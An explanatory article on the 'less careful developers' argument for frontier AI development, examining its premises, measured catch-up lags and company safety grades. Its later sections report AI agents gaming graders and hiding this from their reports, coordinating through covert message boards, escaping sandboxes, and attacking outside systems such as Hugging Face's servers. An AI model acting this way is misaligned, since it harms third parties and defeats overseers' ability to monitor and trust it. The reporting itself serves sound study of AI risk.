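# Building Advanced AI Because Less Careful Developers Will: The Argument and Its Effect on the AI Race

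## The argument, its premises and its terms

The argument from less careful developers is a justification that some artificial intelligence (AI) companies give for building systems they consider dangerous. These companies reason that other developers will build such systems anyway, that some of them care less about safety, and that the world is therefore better off if a careful company stays among the leaders than if it drops out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has followed the argument, and governments use a version in which the rival is another country. Critics answer that a company reasoning this way helps create the race it describes.

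Anthropic states the argument briefly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses in training to shape its models' values and behaviour. It grants that its position is peculiar, since it believes AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history yet develops it. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet that, if powerful AI will arrive whatever the company does, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the field to companies that care less about safety. The argument depends on the premise that powerful AI will arrive regardless, which Anthropic does not defend in that passage. Anthropic also considers only two options there, staying at the frontier or leaving it to others, although a company could do other things, such as pressing for limits that bind everyone. Near the end of the document, it concedes that a wiser and more coordinated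 civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but it bets that taking part does more good than abstaining in the world as it is.

### Terms

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One likely form is a system that can do nearly all the work people do to advance science and technology, including designing its own successors. A frontier developer is an organisation, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest existing level of capability. A developer's lead is how far ahead of the next developer it is in capability, measured in time. Time is the useful measure because a developer six months ahead can test a system for most of those six months before anyone else has its equal.

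Catastrophe could come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, or from misuse, in which people use a system that works as intended for a harmful purpose such as a cyberattack or bioterrorism. A less careful developer is one whose systems are more likely to lead to catastrophe, because its precautions are weaker or its intentions are worse.

Misalignment is the less familiar of these dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a recent example. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm that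 is more capable and no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He says similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too, so a "careful" developer can only mean one that is more careful than others.

### Magma's two risks

Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) gives the dilemma a concrete setting. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, imagines a leading AI company called Magma that has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. Magma also has between six months and two years to take special precautions before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparable system.

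Magma trains its systems on human feedback. The systems attempt many kinds of task, and training reinforces whatever human supervisors judge to be good, even if it only looks good. For example, a system might write a program that corrupts its test environment so that the program seems to work better than it does. If the supervisors miss the trick, training strengthens the system's tendency to look for tricks that supervisors miss. Magma could therefore end up with a system that behaves well in every test but has aims nobody wanted.

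The company therefore faces what Karnofsky calls action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the risk that Magma causes a catastrophe with its own system. For example, Magma might set the system to work making money or curing cancer, and the system might take control from humans in pursuit of some unintended goal once it finds a way to do so. Inaction risk is the risk that someone else causes the catastrophe while Magma holds back. Magma's leaders might build nothing because they want no part in such a danger, and another developer might then deploy a system that is as dangerous or more so. Karnofsky reasons that it could be more dangerous because a company willing to deploy when Magma is not may well be less careful than Magma. Holding back thus leaves the decision to the developers who are least worried about the danger.

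Karnofsky concluded that Magma should try to lower the odds of a catastrophe caused by less cautious developers while avoiding causing one itself. In a later essay, *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he compared the situation to a race across a minefield where a single mine is big enough to endanger all the racers. Unlike real developers, Magma has a fair idea of how far behind the others are.

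### Five premises

Inaction risk is a reason to worry about other developers. It does not yet tell Magma to build anything. To get from the worry to the decision, a developer has to accept five premises:

1. Others will develop transformative AI soon, whatever the careful developer does.
2. Some of them are less careful, and their systems could harm everyone.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can reduce that harm.
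4. The reduction exceeds the risk that the careful developer adds by building.
5. No better course is available, such as stopping, helping a rival or agreeing limits.

Premise 1 depends on the word "soon". If the next developer were fifteen years behind, Magma could stop for a decade to study its systems and still be ahead. Premise 2 depends on the word "everyone". Many industries have careless firms, and a careful competitor can usually leave them to face the legal consequences themselves. It can't do that if one firm's failure can harm people who never dealt with it.

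Premise 3 requires some way for one company's presence to make other companies' systems less dangerous. Karnofsky described several in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, and gather evidence about what advanced systems can do. Amodei calls part of this a "race to the top", meaning competition that pushes developers to match one another's safety practices. It is unclear how close to the front a company must be for any of this to work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself admits a company can run the race to the top from second place.

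Premise 4 is a comparison of probabilities, and a little algebra helps, because the comparison is easy to get wrong. Let *a* be the chance that the careful developer's own system causes a catastrophe. Let *b* be the chance that someone else's system does so if the careful developer holds back, and *c* the chance that someone else's does so if the careful developer builds. Holding back leaves the world with a risk of *b*. Building leaves it with a risk of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), if the two dangers are independent. Premise 4 is then the claim that

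1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) < *b*, which is the same as *a*(1 − *c*) < *b* − *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company puts its own risk at 15% and everyone else's at 30%. The company could correctly say that building halves the danger only if its system replaced the others. Under premise 1 the others arrive anyway, so the company adds its own risk to theirs. If its presence does nothing to make them safer, the total risk rises from 30% to 40.5%. To break even, the company has to bring the risk from everyone else down to about 17.6%, and it lowers the total only if it reduces that risk further. If its presence spurs the others on, so that *c* is larger than *b*, premise 4 is false however careful the company is with its own system.

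So premises 1 and 4 are in tension. The more certain it is that others will build advanced AI regardless, the less a careful developer can claim to be replacing them, and the more it has to show that it changes how they behave. Nobody can measure *a*, *b* or *c* precisely either, a difficulty Karnofsky recognised in the minefield essay. In theory a developer should deploy a system if the risks of not deploying it are greater, but Karnofsky warned that it would be easy to lean towards thinking one's own systems are safer.

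Premise 5 could be false even if premise 4 is true. Premise 4 compares building with being absent, but a company that gives up building could still put its money, skilled staff and the attention it gets from governments to another use. Premise 5 says that every such use would do less good than staying at the frontier, which makes it the broadest of the five premises and the hardest to establish.

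### Planning for others and building because of them

People who discuss the argument often treat two different conclusions as one. The planning claim is that a developer should plan on others reaching transformative AI too. The building claim is that, because others will get there, a careful developer should keep building at the frontier.

The planning claim needs only premises 1 and 2. If other developers will soon have systems that could harm everyone, and some of those developers are careless, then a plan that covers only one's own conduct leaves out a large part of the danger, whether or not one could reduce that danger by building. The building claim also needs premises 3, 4 and 5, and a developer can reject any of these while accepting the planning claim. Suppose Magma's leaders are sure that rivals are a year behind, and conclude that Magma's presence at the frontier mostly makes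 those rivals hurry. They could close the training programme, publish their safety methods, put their engineers to work on defences against other people's AI and lobby for binding rules. Magma would then be planning for a world in which several others build advanced AI, without building it itself.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, moves quickly from the claim that how a company builds AI matters towards the claim that the company should build it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that how one builds powerful AI matters enormously in a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build it. This is a sound reason to care about how companies build AI, but it does not settle whether a given company should build it, since the presence of many builders could equally be a reason to work on restraining all of them.

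Recent conduct also shows that developers can expect competition and still hold back, at least for a while. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company said it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that it would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough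 by then. Neither company has given up frontier development, and Amodei still considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, but the delays show that developers can keep building without building as fast as possible.

### Who holds the argument and who rejects it

Amodei combines this argument with another. In the September essay, Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, or would simply place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Only the second reason is the argument at issue here. Someone moved by the first, for instance by the hope of curing diseases, might want to build AI even in a world with no rivals.

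Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of the building claim. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that too many developers either do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and he rejected the idea that the industry is full of people who would gladly slow down if others did. He thought these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because their chances of winning would improve and recruiting would get easier. If everyone who shared his worries left the field, he expected that progress would slow only slightly and that the result would be worse on balance. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and the family has a large financial stake in it. Later events have also made his reading of rivals' motives slightly less convincing. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI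 and Google DeepMind all expressed support, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, although public support commits them to little.

The reasoning among governments is cruder. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, President Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. This reason relies on premise 1, that the rival will go ahead regardless, but a country that took no care at all could give the same reason.

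Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Mowshowitz rejects premise 4 because he thinks Anthropic's push towards superintelligence induces others to race there too, and that the safety standard it wants them to match is still woefully inadequate. Earlier, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he responded to an essay Amodei published in January 2026. He objected that Amodei ruled out most stronger measures by saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless, and broadly sided on this with Oliver Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes premise 2 as Amodei applies it to China, arguing that being authoritarian at home does not make a government a threat to other countries. Those who want to stop the technology entirely deny premise 5.

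Some people would not be persuaded by the five premises even if all of them were true. Karnofsky acknowledges that many regard work at an AI company as inherently unethical, whereas the premises concern only consequences. Concluding from them that someone should build advanced AI requires a further moral assumption, that it is permissible to expose other people to a grave danger without asking them as long as the danger would otherwise be greater.

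## How soon other developers catch up

According to premise 1, others will develop transformative AI soon, whatever the careful developer does. Nobody can check this directly, since transformative AI does not exist yet. But researchers can measure how long one developer has taken to match another's existing models, and most of their recent estimates are between two and seven months. With a lead that short, Magma could not stop for a decade and stay ahead. It is harder to test whether others would develop transformative AI soon whatever the careful developer did, because all the estimates come from a period in which the leaders kept building.

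### How capability spreads

A follower rarely has to repeat all of the leader's work. The leader had to find out whether an approach would work at all, and paid for the attempts that failed. Once it announces a result, other developers know that the goal can be reached. Four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own, R1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

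Developers who are behind can learn what to try from published research. Staff who change employers bring knowledge that the papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. People move easily between companies in the same city, but less easily between countries. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Some prominent people have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI. But Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what US labs pay and offer less computing power for experiments.

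Followers can also learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer gains some of the stronger model's skill without knowing how anyone produced it. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were illicitly distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The accusations don't establish how much of Kimi K3's skill came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own research.

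A thief could skip the research and training by stealing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's slowdown, reports that the company told investors in October 2026 that it had put off training its next model partly because of the danger of such theft. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* notes that in the same month OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug.

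Other developers don't need to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and adapt. In practice, running one takes a great deal of hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the software nonprofit Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Other AI developers can afford such hardware, so an open release gives them a strong model to build on.

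### Measured gaps

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat its score to the day its weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis describes in *开放权重模型比较* as an item response theory estimate of general capability. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, so that examiners can compare candidates who sat different exams. AI models need this method because the tests change as the models improve.

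On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which put it 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. When they were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

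This kind of lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level only if both improve at the same speed. The frontier rose by 31 points over the 93 days in Raschka's figure for Kimi, or about ten points a month. If Moonshot also gains ten points a month, it will reach the leader's current score of 368 in about three months. At five points a month it will need about six months, and the leader will have improved further by then.

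Other methods give similar results. On the index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla advocates open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

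All of these estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may train on public test questions, either deliberately or because the questions leaked into the training data, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Analysts also disagree about the trend. In the same comparison, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when R1 came out. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis scores and found almost the reverse, with the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by the middle of 2026.

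The leading proprietary developers are closer to one another. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google was nearer the front than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first on another test, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. However, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judged it bad at software engineering. Which company is ahead depends on the month and the test. On this record, none of the three could stop for half a year and expect to still be in front.

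### From test scores to dangerous capability

The lag in harmful abilities may differ from the three-month lag in average scores. The evidence is best for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber skills. It finds that the top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute set 70 tasks, the hardest of them at expert level, and found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months before it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the institute's overall estimate of the lag at four to seven months. Followers seem to lag somewhat further in hacking than in general ability.

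Averages can also hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test in which the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost two or three dollars, compared with 17 to 46 dollars for OpenAI's, and an attacker may accept a lower success rate if several attempts cost the same as one.

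How much harm a model can do depends on its own abilities, however far it trails the leader. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3, which was six months behind the leader, security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unrepaired versions, and it produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Some open-weight models also do little to resist misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

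Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that it no longer matters much whether Anthropic restricts Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is more convincing over a year than over a few months, because during those months the restriction forces attackers to use a weaker model.

Benchmarks are a worse guide to misalignment. They mostly measure what a model can do when asked, but the concern is what a capable system does unasked. Two developers can reach the same score with quite different training, and one model may be much more likely to cheat than the other.

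### If AI does the research

People did most of the research behind the leads measured so far. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could make leads longer. The leader can use the best AI to speed up its research and get a better AI sooner, while a follower with a weaker model gets less help.

Suppose that a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and that the follower's pace stays the same. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the follower is fifteen months of work behind. Raschka's method would give a gap of only seven and a half months, because the leader did that work at double speed.

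Anthropic may already have doubled its pace. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, gives some of the evidence. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also regularly asks Claude to speed up a small AI training program. In May 2025 Claude made it three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

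In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

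METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff to assess AI's overall effect on the company's progress. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the rest, or that the data lacks other companies' best unreleased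 models, since METR examined only Anthropic from the inside.

If AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, even a short lead could matter a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would then bring superintelligence within a year. A three-month lead would be a quarter of that year.

So far, however, the followers have kept up, at least with what the leaders release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, in the same year that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace. Followers can also use AI in their research, including models that the leader sells. The other leading companies have the same advantage as Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in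 March. Amodei likewise describes recursive self-improvement as starting across the industry. A serious weakness of the comparison with open-weight models is that it covers only what companies have released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed. The gap between the models companies use internally may be growing even though the gap between released models is not.

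Epoch AI's test of automated research gives reason to doubt both that the leader's AI will soon improve rapidly without human help and that followers will find copying easy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After a correction for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. These results do not contradict METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic still direct the research and check the results.

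Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data did better, but still did not match it. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Copying a published method evidently takes some skill, although this test covered only one technique, and a real developer trying to catch up would have human engineers.

Secrecy makes copying harder still. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but also called it commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown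 Calls* (2026). If a company keeps its strongest model for its own researchers, outsiders can't distil the model's answers or study it as a product. They would have to hire the company's staff, steal the model's weights or make the discoveries themselves.

### Chips and export controls

As AI does more of the research, a follower's speed depends more on computing power. Anthropic expects that if AI systems could build their own successors, progress would depend entirely on computing power and how efficiently the systems used it. Companies in China would then be at a large disadvantage. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The United States uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and try to preserve that difference.

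Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its supposed advantages do little to make up for it. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot turn the extra power into useful computing without the chips. The shortage also makes it harder to attract researchers, who want to try out their ideas.

Export controls slow followers but do not stop them. Z.ai trained an earlier model, GLM-5, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Access to chips also does not fully determine which followers are ahead. Amazon can buy advanced chips in the United States despite the controls, but its Ergo is still about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi. The controls do not slow Anthropic's nearest rivals, which are American.

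Amodei wants a larger lead over China so that US companies can slow down and still stay ahead. Qian asked people in Washington who favour the same policy how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, premise 1 is hard to test for China, because any gap can be called too small and any catch-up time can be called "soon".

### If the leader stopped

Suppose that the leader would reach some level of capability in January and the nearest follower in April. If the leader stopped, the world could gain more than three months, because the follower's April date depends on the leader's help. By then the follower has seen that the capability is possible, and has perhaps distilled the leader's model and hired some of its staff. Without that help it might need until July, or another two years. R1's arrival four months after o1 is evidence of how fast DeepSeek could follow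 OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of when DeepSeek would have built a reasoning model if OpenAI had never shown that one worked.

How much this matters depends on who stops. If Anthropic alone had stopped in November 2026, OpenAI and Google would still have been at about the same level, and the followers could have learned from them. Anthropic similarly writes that a pause by one lab would change the front-runner without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. For a single company in a close group, then, the claim that others will get there is nearly equivalent to the claim that they would get there about as soon without it.

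Anthropic worries that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up. If all the leaders stopped together, evidence from the last two years suggests that these developers would need some months to reach the point where the leaders had stopped. To go further, they would have to do the kind of research that the leaders had been doing for them, and the measured lags don't indicate how long that would take.

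## Which developers count as less careful, and who judges

A rival that catches up within months is a reason to keep building only if its systems would be more dangerous than one's own. Premise 2 is that some rivals' systems would be more dangerous, and that the harm could reach everyone. People who use the argument have at least three kinds of actor in mind. A careless company might lose control of its AI or cause some other accident. A malicious user, such as a terrorist group, might download an open-weight model and use it to carry out attacks. A hostile state might keep control of its AI and use it to dominate other countries.

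Evidence about one of these actors often doesn't apply to another. A company's poor safety record is a reason to expect accidents, but it isn't evidence that the company's government would attack anyone. The remedies can also conflict. If Anthropic publishes a better way to keep AI systems under control, adopting it would make a careless company less dangerous but would give a hostile state more obedient weapons. So a developer that relies on premise 2 has to say which actors it fears before anyone can check whether its own presence at the frontier helps.

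### Grading the companies

Carefulness has several parts that outsiders could check if companies let them. A careful company tests models for dangerous abilities before release, protects their weights from theft and makes misuse difficult. It also monitors the AI agents it uses internally and delays a model that is not ready. A company can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, a company that publishes its weights doesn't have to worry about their theft, but it gives up most of its control over misuse.

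The broadest public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using published material and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains, which together cover 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the overall results and four of the domains:

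| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
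| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The spread in grades supports the fear that some companies are careless, since the reviewers graded Anthropic far above the companies at the bottom of the table. It doesn't support the idea that carelessness is mainly foreign. The three companies that failed overall are American, Chinese and French, and two Chinese companies finished ahead of xAI. Anthropic got only a D+, the same grade as OpenAI, in existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophes that the argument is about.

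These grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe, so they can't be used in the inequality behind premise 4. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies that publish more have an advantage, because information sharing is one of the six domains and reviewers can't give credit for tests they don't know about. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

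Willingness to delay is especially hard to grade. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed signs that Anthropic is racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were very costly. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up revenue for safety in some decisions and still race in others.

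Some of what makes a company careful doesn't appear in its documents. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned, saying that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that outsiders should look at culture as well as rules. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and considers Anthropic's culture stronger than its competitors' but still inadequate.

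### Accidents at the highest-graded companies

Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI, the company in second place, had the accident that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. In May the company was training several internal models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Agents used the service as a message board and found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them.

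An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents crashed Artifactory by overloading it, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their staff closed the security hole they had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another message board.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and eventually broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but thought the grader would also check how they got it.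 OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated the incident together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm three days later, and the company needed another day to link its agents to the attack.

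The institute had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company runs a broad range of tests. The accident happened during one of those tests, which had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Testing for dangerous abilities is normally a sign of care, but testing agents this capable can itself cause harm if the company doesn't contain and watch them.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This is less alarming than agents breaking through controls, as OpenAI's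 did, but Claude still attacked real targets and Anthropic was slow to notice. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases in July but missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's first explanation was also more favorable to the company than its later one. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in writing that the configuration error was the cause and that the cases were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that position.

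Known accidents are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville read Chinese developers' technical papers and found reports of agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but none of an agent attacking an outside organisation. Neither China nor the United States requires companies to tell the public about such an attack, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred. The security firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got out of a sandbox for British government cyber tests, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

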